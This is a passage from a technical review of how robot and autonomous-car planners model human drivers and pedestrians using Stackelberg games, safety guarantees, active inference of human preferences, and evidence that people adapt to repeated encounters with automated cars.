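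The robot has to assume some limit on how misleading the person can be. In the role-inference example, a follower who alternates between slowing and holding speed would bring the robot's belief back to one half every two seconds, so the robot would never learn the person's role. Bajcsy and colleagues therefore allow only actions that are reasonably likely for someone with the person's true goal.

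They used the result in a simulated left turn across a driver who might go straight or turn. The robot guards against both possibilities at first, then commits to a plan for one of them. When it started with equal belief in the two and committed after a third of a second, the closest distance between the cars averaged −0.76 metres, so they overlapped. When it waited for the calculated worst-case time, the average was 0.55 metres. The robot that waited also finished 3.4 metres from its goal, compared with 6.9 metres for one that guarded against both possibilities throughout. But the driver always had one of the two goals in the model, so the calculation only limits how long the robot needs to choose between models and doesn't help if neither is right.

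Tian's monitor computes each unsafe set as though the robot would learn nothing more during the next two seconds. *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes the belief update in the safety game. The robot accounts for future changes in its belief when it plans, and the simulated person may try to mislead it. In the paper's main example, a car approaches someone crossing the road who may be a pedestrian or a much faster Segway rider. The car guards against each type of person only while it assigns that type a probability of at least 20%.

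The guarantee therefore depends on what Hu and colleagues call the inference hypothesis: everything the person does is possible for some type that the robot still considers plausible. When this held in a version small enough to solve exactly, the car did not fail in any of 1,000 trials. It took 4.7 seconds on average, compared with 6.3 for a car that always guarded against both types. When the person could also act as a type the car considered only 5% likely, the car failed in 3.3% of trials, while the more cautious car did not fail in any.

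The full version also includes nine possible destinations and needs neural networks to approximate the solution. A trial counts as a failure if the car collides or leaves the road, and the figures in brackets also count trials in which the car ran out of time.

| Simulated person | Guarding against every type | Deception Game |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary who keeps to the inference hypothesis | 22.3% (84.6%) | 5.7% (5.9%) |
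| Adversary who may break it | 8.1% (84.4%) | 36.4% (36.4%) |
| Noisily rational walker | 5.2% (54.5%) | 0.5% (0.7%) |

With the ordinary walker, the new method was safer and far more likely to finish. But it failed more than four times as often as the cautious car against an adversary who could break the inference hypothesis. The cautious car also failed sometimes, which shows that worst-case protection is no longer guaranteed when a neural network only approximates it.

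### Measuring how often the protection fails

In June 2026, Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, returned to the same road crossing to measure how reliable such an approximation is. The method is conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses a test sample to bound how often a system will fail. If $k$ of $N$ simulated encounters fail, it finds a failure rate $\varepsilon$ high enough that so few failures would be very unlikely:

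$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^{i}(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}\le 10^{-5}$$

With 438 failures in 20,000 encounters, the certified safety rate is at least 97.34%. Most of the failures came from wrong inference. The robot failed in 338 of the 475 encounters where the person acted outside its inferred limits, and in only 100 of the other 19,525.

Hu therefore trained a classifier to predict, from the start of an encounter, whether the robot's inference will be correct. When the classifier rejects an encounter, as it does roughly 5% of the time, the robot either hands control to a human driver or switches to a more cautious system. The robot failed in 107 of 20,000 accepted encounters, which raises the certified rate to 99.21%. Its inference was wrong in 101 of those 107 failures, so people who don't fit the model remain the main cause of failure.

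The certificate applies to one simulated opponent whose behavior is fixed. Hu argues that this opponent is unusually hostile, so real people should cause fewer failures. That is plausible for deliberate attacks, but an opponent trained to exploit the robot won't necessarily make a distracted driver's mistakes. The proof also assumes that the robot's safety system does not change how people behave.

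Two papers from November 2025 drop that last assumption. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) points out that a robot's safety margin depends on recorded behaviour, but people behave differently once the robot adopts a new margin. Its method therefore alternates between updating the robot's policy and recalibrating the margin. Binny (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, takes a similar approach and gives conditions under which the repeated adjustments converge.

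*Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) has the robot adjust the margin during the encounter, keeping more distance when its predictions of people are uncertain. In a simulated crowd, this method stayed within its guaranteed level of risk, while a standard safety filter behaved unsafely.

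## What can a robot learn by acting and watching the response?

A robot that always waits in the merging game never finds out which role a driver is playing, because leaders and followers both go when the way is clear. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Both explanations predict the same observations, so more observations of the same kind don't help. The robot can tell the roles apart only by starting to merge, which can end in a crash.

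If drivers choose without error and the driver is a follower with probability $p$, merging outright is worth $24p-20$ and waiting is worth 1, as before. Now give the robot a third option. It can edge towards the lane, see whether the driver slows down, and then either merge or drop back, at a cost of half a point in lost time. A follower slows, so the robot merges and earns 4. A leader holds their speed, so the robot waits and earns 1. Edging over is therefore worth

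$$4p+(1-p)-0.5=0.5+3p$$

At $p=0.5$, edging over is worth 2 points, compared with 1 for waiting and −8 for merging outright. It is the best option whenever $p$ is between about 0.17 and 0.98. Even a robot that is 90% sure the person is a follower, and would merge if its only other option were to wait, does better by edging over first.

This test works only on drivers who treat the start of a merge as a commitment. A follower who realises that the robot can still drop back will hold their speed, so the robot will not be able to tell them from a leader.

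### Why a noisy person can reveal more

A driver's rewards raise a similar problem. If the person always best-responds, the robot sees them yield to every merge and learns only that yielding is better for them. If the person chooses noisily, the frequency of their mistakes also reveals the size of the gain, because the logarithm of the odds equals β times the difference in reward:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{yield})}{P(\text{go})}=\beta\,\big[R_H(\text{yield})-R_H(\text{go})\big]$$

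Someone who yields to 90% of merges has odds of 9 to 1, and ln 9 is about 2.2. If the robot knows that yielding gains them 22 points, then 2.2 = 22β, so β is about 0.1. If it instead knows that β is 0.1, it can work out that yielding gains them about 22 points.

The robot can't learn both β and the rewards from choices alone, because they only appear multiplied together. A careful driver who minds a crash moderately and a careless driver who minds it a lot may yield equally often. The robot can still learn ratios. The same driver yields 40% of the time when the robot waits, which gives a log-odds of −0.4. Yielding to a merge therefore matters 5.5 times as much to them as going when the way is clear, whatever β is.

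The robot needs only the product of β and the reward scale to predict this driver's next response. The scale itself matters when the planner adds the person's reward to its own, as the courteous planner from Burger and colleagues does. With the payoffs used so far, that robot waits once the weight α on the person's reward exceeds 0.6. If the person's rewards were ten times as large and β a tenth as large, the threshold would fall to 0.13.

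Only a moderate amount of noise in people's responses helps the robot learn. The table shows roughly how many responses to a merge the robot would need to see to estimate the 22-point gain with a standard error of 10%, if it already knew β.

| β | Share of merges to which the person yields | Merges the robot must observe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 55% | 8,400 |
| 0.05 | 75% | 440 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 230 |
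| 0.2 | 99% | 430 |
| 0.5 | 99.998% | 49,000 |

At low β the person chooses almost at random, and at high β mistakes are too rare to count. Even at β = 0.1, about 23 of the 230 merges would end in a crash, so a real robot would have to learn from smaller moves or from recordings of other cars.

### Recovering rewards from noisy responses

A robot can learn from a person who optimises perfectly if it can commit to merging with a known probability. In the merging game, this person switches from going to yielding when the probability of a merge passes 2/13, and the robot can work out the ratio of 5.5 from that switching point. Larger games have many switching points, and in the worst case the number of trials needed to find them grows exponentially with the number of actions. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) proves that the leader does not need this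 search when the follower is noisy, a result it calls the blessing of bounded rationality.

If the leader could see the follower's exact choice probabilities, it would need to test only as many strategies as it has actions, however many actions the follower has. In the merging game, that means one merge and one wait. In practice the leader sees a single choice each time, so it has to estimate the probabilities from repeated trials. The number of trials it needs is then of the order of

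$$\frac{m\,\log(mn/\delta)}{\rho\,\varepsilon^{2}}$$

where $m$ and $n$ are the numbers of leader and follower actions, δ is the allowed chance of failure, and ε/β is the allowed error in the rewards. The probability of the follower's rarest response, ρ, is what limits the blessing. It shrinks rapidly as the follower becomes more rational, and the number of trials grows to match.

For the result to hold, the leader must already know β, and the follower must know the leader's strategy and respond by the logit formula with fixed payoffs. The leader must also be free to choose what to test, which on a road would include merges it expects to go badly.

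When a follower almost always gives the same response, Wu and colleagues have the leader mix in other actions at random to find a strategy that leaves the follower less certain. This improved learning in their simulations, but the method still performed worse as the follower approached perfect rationality. The method would be hard to use in traffic because drivers rarely know the probability that a robot will merge.

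The simulations used randomly generated games, typically with ten actions for each player, and up to ten million trials, with no human participants. Wu and colleagues cite experiments in which β was between 4 and 16 when rewards ran from 0 to 1. The person's rewards in the merging game span 24 points, so the equivalent range for β is about 0.17 to 0.67. A driver at the lower end would refuse about one merge in 40, and a driver at the upper end about one in 2.3 million. If those laboratory values applied to driving, some drivers would be too rational for the robot to learn much from.

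Rare responses can matter most. In one of the paper's examples, the follower always earns 1 from one action and 0.9 from the other, so a perfect follower never picks the worse one. A leader that relies on this chooses an action worth 1.1 instead of one worth 0.9. But if the follower slips and picks the worse action, the leader loses 99 points, while the alternative would have earned it 100. A leader that has seen some slips knows how much weight to give them.

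Follower responses also can't reveal how much the person prefers one robot action to another, however many the robot observes. Each response compares the person's options under a single robot action, so adding the same amount to both of those payoffs changes nothing. Suppose the person gets 5 for yielding to a merge and −17 for going, instead of 2 and −20. As a follower, they behave exactly as before. As a leader, they would now yield, because letting the robot merge is worth 5 to them and going first is worth only 4. Wu and colleagues point out that a leader doesn't need this information to plan against a follower. A robot that is unsure whether the person is leading or following does need it.

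### Choosing the most revealing move

A robot can also choose its actions partly for what the responses will reveal. Ward, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Inverse Learning in Stackelberg Trajectory Games*, give the leader a short list of hypotheses about the follower's objective. For each one, the leader predicts where the follower would go in response to a planned trajectory. Each prediction is a bell curve around an expected path. The leader's movements shift the centre of the curve but not its width, so the leader looks for a trajectory that moves the centres as far apart as possible relative to the widths:

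$$\max_{u_L}\;\min_{i<j}\;\sum_{t}\big\lVert \xi_t^{i}-\xi_t^{j}\big\rVert^2_{(\Lambda_t^{i})^{-1}+(\Lambda_t^{j})^{-1}}$$

Here $\xi_t^i$ is the follower's expected state at time $t$ under hypothesis $i$, and $\Lambda_t^i$ measures the spread around it. The method maximises the distance between the two hypotheses that are hardest to tell apart, so that no pair is easily confused. It also penalises abrupt changes in the leader's controls. The leader carries out one step, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and plans again.

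An equivalent measure for the merging game adds up how surprising each role's typical behaviour would be if the person were in the other role. At β = 0.1, it is about 1.08 when the robot merges and 0.01 when it waits. By this measure, merging separates leaders from followers about 110 times as well as waiting.

Ward and colleagues simulated two games, each with three hypotheses and 100 runs. In a pursuit game, the leader controlled three small vehicles and had to work out which one the follower was chasing. The method sent the vehicles in different directions, and the leader's belief came orders of magnitude closer to the truth than when they moved at random. In the other game, a driving assistant suggested a trajectory to find out whether a driver tended to go below, at or above the suggested speed. The method had a clear advantage only after the first six seconds. Ward and colleagues attribute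 the delay to the road boundaries and the smaller range of possible movements, which limited how much a trajectory could reveal.

Both comparisons are with random movement, so they do not show how much faster the method learns than a robot that drives normally and watches. Normal driving may be more or less informative than random driving. The simulated followers also matched one of the hypotheses exactly and received the leader's planned trajectory in advance. The method doesn't include collision avoidance, so it could not decide how far to edge towards another car. It also ignores the possibility that a follower will deceive the leader, as a driver does when they hold their speed because they know the robot can drop back.

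### Paying for information

Edging over lowers the robot's score by half a point, so the robot also has to decide when information is worth the loss. *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2025) includes this trade-off. The leader estimates unknown numbers in the follower's cost function instead of choosing from a list of hypotheses. After each response, it finds the values that make everything it has seen most probable.

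The robot chooses its next action using Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probabilities of the possible responses change with the unknown numbers. In the merging game, the Fisher information in one response about the gain from yielding is $\beta^2 q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the chance that the person yields. The number of merges in the earlier table is inversely proportional to this Fisher information.

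One version of the method simply picks the most informative action. Another minimises

$$\text{expected cost}-\rho_t\times\text{information}$$

where $\rho_t$ here is the value the leader puts on information in round $t$. It falls towards zero over time, so the leader explores early and later concentrates on its own cost. Chen and colleagues prove that the estimates approach the true values and, when costs are quadratic, that the leader's actions approach the Stackelberg equilibrium. They have no guarantee about how quickly this happens.

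They tested both versions on a simulated game with three unknown numbers. Over 50 runs of 20 rounds, the most informative actions gave less variable estimates than random actions did. Over 300 runs of 100 rounds, the leader that also sought information got closer to the equilibrium at first than one that only minimised its expected cost, but after enough rounds the two did about equally well.

The leader that never explored caught up partly because it learned from the follower's responses whatever action it took. The proofs assume that any difference in the follower's costs shows up in their response to every leader action, but this assumption fails in the merging game. If the robot wrongly believes that the driver hardly minds a crash, it expects the driver to go in front of it, so it waits. No crash can happen while it waits, so nothing the driver does reveals how much they would mind one,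 and the robot keeps waiting.

A robot that valued information highly enough would test its belief. But the rule that Chen and colleagues suggest cuts this value almost to zero whenever two successive estimates are nearly the same, on the assumption that the robot has learned enough. The estimate also stays the same when a robot waits and learns nothing, so the rule could prevent the robot from starting to explore. The method also assumes that the person's costs stay fixed, so gathering information about someone whose costs change needs a different kind of planner.

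### Being easy to predict

The person may also be learning about the robot. Stackelberg games usually assume that the follower knows the leader's strategy, but a pedestrian can estimate an automated car's strategy only from its past behaviour. In *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?*, Karabag, Smith and colleagues (2023) study a leader who uses the same strategy in every encounter and a follower who estimates it from how often the leader has taken each action. They define the inferability gap as the reward that the leader loses because the follower has to estimate the strategy instead of knowing it.

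In their example, a car can stop or proceed, and a pedestrian can wait or cross. Each cell lists the car's reward first.

| | Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Car stops | 0, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Car proceeds | 2, 0 | −8, 1 |

The pedestrian does better to wait if the car stops more than half the time. So if the pedestrian knew the car's strategy, the car should stop just over half the time. The pedestrian would then wait, and the car would earn about 1 point per encounter.

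Now suppose the pedestrian has seen the car once. If it stopped, they expect it to stop again, so they wait and the car earns 1 on average. If it proceeded, they expect it to proceed again, so they cross. The car then averages −4, because about half the time it proceeds and has to make an emergency stop. The two cases are about equally likely, so the car averages −1.5 in this encounter, and the inferability gap is 2.5 points.

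A car that always stops has no gap after a single encounter, because the pedestrian can predict it correctly from one observation, but it earns 0 every time. For the second encounter alone, the best strategy is to stop 90% of the time, which earns an average of 0.1. The car can stop less often as the pedestrian sees more of its behavior.

Karabag and colleagues prove that, for several kinds of game and follower, the gap after $k$ encounters is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt{k}$, and that this limit also falls as the strategy becomes less random. For a given strategy, halving the limit therefore takes four times as many encounters. Their planning method subtracts a penalty for randomness from the leader's reward, which improved the leader's early results in simulation. In a driving simulator with human participants, the automated car also earned more reward when its strategy was less random,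 although it would have earned less against someone who knew the strategy.

The merging game has no such conflict, because the robot's best commitment is to merge every time, which is predictable. The problem arises when the robot's best strategy is to act unpredictably. It can also arise by accident. Karabag and colleagues point out that a car may follow an exact rule based on its distance from the pedestrian, but a pedestrian who can't judge that distance will see it stop only some of the time.

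Exploration has a drawback beyond its immediate effects, because a robot that sometimes edges over only to test a driver, and sometimes because it means to merge, is harder for that driver to predict. Methods that choose the most informative action account for what the robot learns from the driver but not for this loss of predictability.

### When the correct model costs more

*When the Correct Model Fails* (Salinas-Rodriguez, Rogers and Li, 2025) shows that a robot that has learned how a person responds can do worse by planning with that knowledge than by planning with a wrong model. In the paper's game, the follower responds by the same rule throughout. The leader starts with a belief about that rule and makes a plan. Partway through, it receives an updated belief, which may be the same as before, and plans again for the remaining time. The correct model fails if the leader's total cost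 would have been lower with some wrong belief.

With open-loop plans, replanning causes the failure. A Stackelberg plan works partly because the follower acts now on what the leader says it will do later. Once the follower has acted, the leader has no reason to keep to the plan. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent.

In a numerical example, two players push a number from 7.6 towards zero over five steps, each trying to keep both the distance from zero and their own effort small. With the correct belief, the leader announces a strong push at first and then slight pushes away from zero for the last three steps. This plan gives the follower a reason to work harder early on. After three steps, the leader plans again and pushes towards zero instead.

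With the wrong belief, the leader puts the follower's cost of effort at about half its true value. Its first push is therefore only half as strong as it would be with the correct belief, because it expects the follower to do the rest. The follower does push much harder, though less willingly than the leader expects. The last row of the table shows what the leader's cost would have been if it had carried out the same announced plans to the end.

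| Leader's cost | Correct belief | Wrong belief |
|---|---|---|
| First three steps | 1,443 | 1,228 |
| After planning again | 51 | 163 |
| Total | 1,494 | 1,391 |
| Total without planning again | about 1,650 | about 1,920 |

The wrong belief lowers the leader's cost by 7% only because the leader replans. If the leader kept to its original plan, the correct belief would always give the lowest cost. Salinas-Rodriguez and colleagues also prove that the correct belief is best for the remaining steps if both beliefs would have led the players to the same state by the time of the update, but the states rarely match.

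Robots normally replan as they act, and Sadigh's planner did so after every step. The follower in this example doesn't account for this and assumes the leader will follow its announced plan. A person who had seen the leader change its plan several times might stop believing its announcements.

With feedback strategies, planning again changes nothing if the leader's belief stays the same, but a correct model of the follower may still not give the leader its lowest cost. The leader chooses the best rule for each step given the rules it will use later, and these choices need not form the best overall strategy. When they don't, some wrong belief about the follower leads the leader to a better strategy. In an eight-step example, the leader thought the follower cared far more about reaching the target than they did, so it did almost nothing. The follower roughly doubled their effort at any given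 distance from the target, and the leader's cost fell from 347 to 299. The leader gained by making the follower worse off, as a robot car does when it counts on other drivers to brake.

Salinas-Rodriguez and colleagues tested how often this happens in sets of 1,000 simulated encounters, in which the leader tried to avoid a follower that was tracking it, avoiding it or indifferent to it. A wrong belief sometimes gave the lowest cost when the follower was tracking or avoiding the leader, but the correct belief always did when the follower was indifferent. On average, the correct belief came closest to the lowest cost in every case, and the wrong beliefs led to much higher costs. A leader that updated its belief from the follower's movements did nearly as well as possible on average.

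A designer therefore still has good reason to make the robot's model of people accurate. But a high reward is poor evidence that the model is right. A robot that adjusts the model by trial and error to raise its own reward could end up with one that wrongly predicts people will be eager to make room for it.

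## What is lost when the human model is assumed fixed?

A human model that predicts people well today can fail next month because people learn from interacting with the robot. A driver who braked the first time an automated car pulled in ahead may have learned by the tenth time that the car backs off when challenged.

### What "fixed" means

A fixed human model still lets the person react to the robot. What never changes is the rule that turns the robot's behaviour into a reaction. Sagheb and colleagues make this precise by splitting the person's behaviour into two parts:

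$$a_H=\pi(s,z),\qquad z_{\text{next}}=g_\phi(s,a_R,a_H,z)$$

Here $s$ is the physical state, such as the positions of both cars, and $z$ is the person's current strategy, such as driving defensively. The rule φ determines how that strategy changes in response to events. A human model is fixed if φ is constant or missing.

The optimal responder has no φ. Its $z$ is the robot's plan, and the modeled person always picks the best action against that plan. If the robot repeats a merge from the same starting position, the model predicts the same response every time.

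Models with a hidden strategy $z$ let the strategy change between encounters, but they assume that the pattern of change, φ, is constant. Suppose a driver always moves into the lane where the robot last passed them. The lane is $z$, and a robot can learn the pattern by watching. If the driver starts avoiding that lane instead, the robot predicts the wrong lane until it has learned the new pattern. In simulations by Sagheb and colleagues, a robot of this kind had to relearn people's behaviour whenever the pattern changed.

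A robot can learn a lot about a person and still have a fixed model of them. When it infers a person's β, reasoning level or role, its belief changes, but each hypothesis still assumes that the person responds in a fixed way. Khan and Fridovich-Keil's filter lets a driver change role, but with the same probability whatever the robot has done.

### A driver who yields a little less each time

Suppose the robot plays the merging game with the same driver 12 times. The driver yields to a merge with probability 0.98 in the first round, and this probability falls by 0.02 each round, but the robot keeps predicting 0.98. As in the role-inference example, the driver goes if the robot waits, so waiting is worth 1 and merging is better only while the probability of yielding is above 0.875.

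| Round | Chance that the person yields | Value of merging, as the robot predicts it | True value of merging | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 3.52 | 3.52 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 3.52 | 1.12 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.86 | 3.52 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.82 | 3.52 | −0.32 | 1 |
| 12 | 0.76 | 3.52 | −1.76 | 1 |

From round 7, merging is no longer worthwhile. Over rounds 7 to 12, the expected total is −3.36 points for merging and 6 for waiting, so the robot loses 9.36 points by keeping its prediction fixed. Over all 12 rounds, it averages a total of 10.56 points, less than the 12 it would have earned by never merging. It predicts about one crash in every 50 merges, but by round 12 the true rate is about one in four.

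There is a 64% chance that the driver yields in all of the first six rounds, in which case the robot gets no warning before merging stops being worthwhile.

Learning from the record doesn't help much if the robot assumes that the driver's rule is constant. Suppose that the robot replaces its prediction with the share of past merges to which the driver yielded, and that this share matches the true average. After 11 rounds this share is 0.88, so the robot merges again in round 12. The early rounds count as much as the recent ones, so the robot stops only in round 13, after losing the same 9.36 points.

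### Thirty-six encounters with an automated car

The decline in this example is invented. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022) tested whether real people change in a similar way. The 2025 paper reports the same experiment, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

In a simulation, each participant encountered an automated car 12 times on a highway, 12 times at an intersection and 12 times in a roundabout. The car planned as the leader of a Stackelberg game and treated every encounter as a new game. Its reward was higher the slower the person drove, and it lost 10 points for a collision. The person's score rose with their own speed, and they lost 10 points for leaving the road and 100 for a collision. The car planned as if the person would maximise this score.

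The researchers recruited 63 people online and kept the 45 who correctly answered questions about the procedure. These participants watched an animation of the start of each encounter, then chose from a menu whether to yield or try to pass. Ten of the 12 people recruited in person also passed the check. They drove with a steering wheel and pedals, and the researchers measured how far they travelled along the road in a fixed time, called lane progress.

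The table compares the first encounter with the last. Negative values mean that people passed more often, or got further, at the end.

| Setting | Passing, 45 people online | Lane progress, 10 people in person |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | Z = −4.583, p < 0.001 | t(9) = −2.4, p < 0.05 |
| Intersection | Z = −3.838, p < 0.001 | t(9) = −3.1, p < 0.05 |
| Roundabout | Z = −1.155, p = 0.248 | t(9) = −5.6, p < 0.001 |
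| All three | Z = −5.798, p < 0.001 | t(29) = −5.952, p < 0.001 |

Online participants passed the car significantly more often by the end, except in the roundabout, where they rarely yielded even at first, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way. In-person drivers made more progress in all three settings. Sagheb and colleagues conclude that people learned to ignore or avoid the car's attempts to influence them.

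### Did people learn about the robot or about the game?

Drivers in a simulator usually improve with practice, and better drivers get further, so the researchers had in-person participants practise in each setting without the automated car until they reached expert-level scores. This should remove most of the improvement in steering, but it cannot remove improvement in getting round another car, because participants had no other car to practise with.

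The online results are useful here because choosing from a menu takes no driving skill. But people online may have learned that passing generally scores well in this game, which is different from learning how this particular car behaves.

This experiment had no comparison car, which would have helped to separate these explanations. If people had also got further each time against a car that kept to its lane at a steady speed, the improvement would have had little to do with the planner.

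The in-person sample is also smaller than the combined test suggests. The test's 29 degrees of freedom come from counting ten people three times, once per setting, as if they were 30 independent drivers. The separate tests avoid this problem, but the highway result would no longer be significant after a standard correction for running three tests.

The roundabout results are puzzling. Online participants hardly ever yielded in that scenario, so the robot had little influence to lose, yet it is where the in-person drivers improved most clearly. The two groups may have behaved differently. But if the in-person drivers also rarely yielded at first, their later improvement would suggest better driving more than a decline in the robot's influence.

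The robot's goal matters too. Apart from collisions, every gain in the participants' speed was an equal loss to the robot, so they had a strong reason to find ways round it. In the merging game, the robot wants to enter the lane, not to slow the driver down for its own sake. Once it has committed to merging, it is best for both if the driver yields. People might adapt more slowly, or not at all, to a robot whose plan also suits them.

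The experiment is therefore good evidence that people yield less as they get used to a car that keeps trying to slow them down, but weaker evidence that they would do the same with a car that only needed a gap. In a later experiment by the same group, 11 people repeatedly crossed paths with a small drone that used the same kind of planner. The drone had to back away for longer in the last eight of 25 encounters than in the first eight, but the difference was not significant. The reported p-value of 0.09 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.18.

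*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the missing comparison. Thirty people each drove a simulated car through 20 merges with each of three automated cars, in a balanced order. Their lane progress rose over time with the car that predictably gave way and stayed lower with the two less predictable cars. General practice should have helped drivers with all three, so this supports the idea that people learn how a particular car behaves. However, none of the three was a standard Stackelberg planner. Mun and colleagues tested that planner only in simulation, where it lost its influence over the course of 20 merges. They had programmed the simulated driver to turn aggressive after being confident about the robot's intentions for several steps, so this result is weak evidence about real drivers.

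### Learning to bully a polite car

*Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) reports an earlier experiment with a proper comparison group. In its online game, a person and an automated car approach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends, and the car that starts closer has right of way. Participants played 20 rounds and started closer in half of them. They earned 13 cents a round, minus a cent for every two seconds they took to cross.

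In the control group of 18 people, the automated car always backed off the bridge if the person drove onto it. The other 37 people faced a car that behaved the same way until they bullied it, meaning they took the bridge when the car had right of way. The car then punished them in the next round and returned to normal if they stopped bullying it.

To choose the punishment, Cooper and colleagues modified the Stackelberg problem. The car maximises its own reward against a person who best-responds, but must also keep the person's reward at or below a limit θ:

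$$\max_{\pi_R}\;V_R(\pi_R,\pi_H^*)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_H(\pi_R,\pi_H^*)\le\theta$$

Here $\pi_R$ is the car's policy, $\pi_H^*$ is the person's best response to it, and $V_R$ and $V_H$ are their expected rewards. Without the limit, the best policy is always to take the bridge first. With θ set at 2 cents, the car blocks the bridge for 18 seconds before it finishes crossing. Blocking it forever would hurt the person more, but the car would never get across either.

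In the control group, 16 people bullied the car at least once, and all 16 did it again. Of the 31 who bullied the punishing car, 17 did it again and 14 stopped after one round. A difference this large would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.0016). In a survey afterwards, one control participant said they had noticed that the car always backed away and had started going first every time. Only 32% of the control group thought their own driving was fair, compared with 73% of those who faced the punishing car.

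Practice cannot easily explain this result, because both groups played the same game and the car behaved the same way in both until a participant first bullied it. The punishing car also honked, so the difference does not come from the punishment alone. Without the horn, people had not understood why the car was blocking them.

The control car followed a hard-coded cautious rule, so the experiment doesn't test a game-based planner. It does show that people's responses to a car can change within a few rounds once they learn what they can get away with. Experience can also strengthen a robot's influence, as it did for the 14 people who stopped. The car planned each punishment with a fixed best-response model, but the deterrent worked because people remembered the punishment in later rounds. A fixed model that treats each round as a separate game can't represent the effect of that memory.

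### Losing influence without losing safety

A robot can lose its influence without becoming dangerous. The cautious car on the bridge repeatedly lost its right of way, but it backed off instead of crashing. The risk is greater when a robot acts on an outdated prediction. In the merging game, the robot crashes because it still expects the driver to yield.

Sagheb and colleagues simulated a driver who starts as a follower. The driver becomes a leader if the robot has merged in front of them in more than three of the last six encounters, and becomes a follower again only after a crash. Over 100 encounters, a planner with a fixed model of the driver had significantly more collisions than one that expected drivers to switch roles. The simulation shows how a fixed model can cause crashes, but not how often real drivers would behave this way, because the researchers wrote the switching rule.

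They also had 20 people drive through a simulated intersection 30 times with each planner. The fixed planner again had significantly more collisions than one that modelled adaptation. This is the best evidence that assuming a fixed human model reduces safety, although the statistical test treated repeated encounters with the same 20 people as independent. It also counted collisions across all 30 encounters, so some of the difference may come from how the planners drove at the start, before anyone had adapted.

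### Mistaking a changed expectation for a changed goal

A robot that infers people's rewards from their behaviour can also misjudge what they want. In the repeated merging game, suppose the robot starts with the correct payoffs, in which yielding to a merge gains the driver 22 points. A noisily rational driver with β of about 0.18 yields 98% of the time. By round 12, the driver yields only 76% of the time. If the robot holds β fixed, it would calculate from the noisy-choice formula that yielding now gains the driver only about 6.5 points, and conclude that the driver's value for a crash has gone from −20 to about −4.5.

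The driver may dislike crashing as much as ever but have come to believe that, if they go, there is a 65% chance the robot will pull back and let them through. Going is then worth about −4.5 to them on average, and they yield 76% of the time without any change in their payoffs.

The two explanations fit the same behaviour but call for different responses from the robot. If the driver doesn't mind crashing, merging is worth −1.76 and the robot should wait. If the driver expects the robot to pull back, the robot could make it clear that it won't. The driver would then yield 98% of the time again, and merging would be worth 3.52. A robot with a fixed model can't choose between these explanations because it can't represent the second.

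Even when a model includes the person's beliefs, they are hard to infer from actions. In Mun and colleagues' model, a driver who thinks the robot will give way starts to put more weight on progress and less on safety. Only those weights affect the driver's actions directly, so the robot can infer the belief only indirectly. Recorded actions alone were not enough to work out real drivers' beliefs, so the researchers had to add their own assumptions about how beliefs shape driving. The accuracy they report for real drivers therefore partly measures how well the robot's estimates agree with those assumptions.

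The mathematics shows that a planner with a fixed model can get someone's goals wrong. Neither group measured how often this happens, so their experiments don't show how common the mistake would be on a road.

### When a fixed model is good enough

People can change their behaviour greatly while following a fixed rule. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, had people play a simple game against a computer. Each person moved a mouse or a finger to make a bar on the screen as short as possible. The bar's height depended on their action and on the computer's, which they couldn't see. The computer had its own cost to minimise and kept adjusting its behaviour.

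Each of the three experiments had 20 participants. In the first, play settled near the Nash equilibrium when the machine adjusted slowly. When it adjusted quickly, it was effectively best-responding to the person, and play settled near the Stackelberg equilibrium with the person as leader. In the second, the machine repeatedly estimated how people responded to it and chose its best policy given that estimate. People changed their policies in turn, and both sides moved towards the predicted equilibrium.

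In the third experiment, the machine adjusted how strongly its action depended on the person's, in whichever direction lowered its own cost. Over repeated rounds, it steered people close to the outcome that was best for it but worse for them. Its influence therefore grew with experience, the opposite of what happened in the driving study. People adapted throughout all three experiments, but a model in which they best-respond to the machine's current policy predicted where they would end up.

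This is good evidence that best response can reliably predict where people settle when the task is simple and they get continuous feedback, but it doesn't show that the model predicts how they get there. Chasnov and colleagues also gave people one smooth control and a cost they could see at every moment. A driver, by contrast, may have to choose between quite different manoeuvres, such as braking and changing lanes, and learns the cost of a bad choice only afterwards.

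The result suggests another interpretation of the driving study. A Stackelberg planner predicts a driver's best response to a fixed plan, but a robot that replans may pull back, and a driver who foresees this does better to keep going. As drivers learn this, they may yield less while still optimising. The planner's error would then lie more in what it assumes drivers are responding to than in assuming that they respond well.

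A fixed model can also be adequate because small errors don't change the robot's choice. If the driver in the repeated game levelled off at yielding 90% of the time, the robot would estimate the value of merging at 3.52 instead of 1.6, but it would still be right to merge. It would also be right in every round if it met the driver only six times. Mun and colleagues accept that fixed models may be sufficient for one-off encounters.

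One-off encounters may be less common than they seem, though. Karabag and colleagues treat a version of a car's software as the strategy a leader commits to. A commuter might never meet the same automated car twice but meet hundreds running the same software. Each car would treat the commuter as a stranger, while the commuter would already know how the car would behave.

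## How can a planner model a person who adapts to the robot?

If experience with a robot changes how people respond to it, the planner needs a model of that change. Sagheb and colleagues get one by adding an equation to the fixed model. The fixed model holds constant the rule φ by which the person's strategy $z$ changes. In the new model, experience changes φ too:

$$\phi_{\text{next}}=g_l(s,a_R,a_H,\phi)$$

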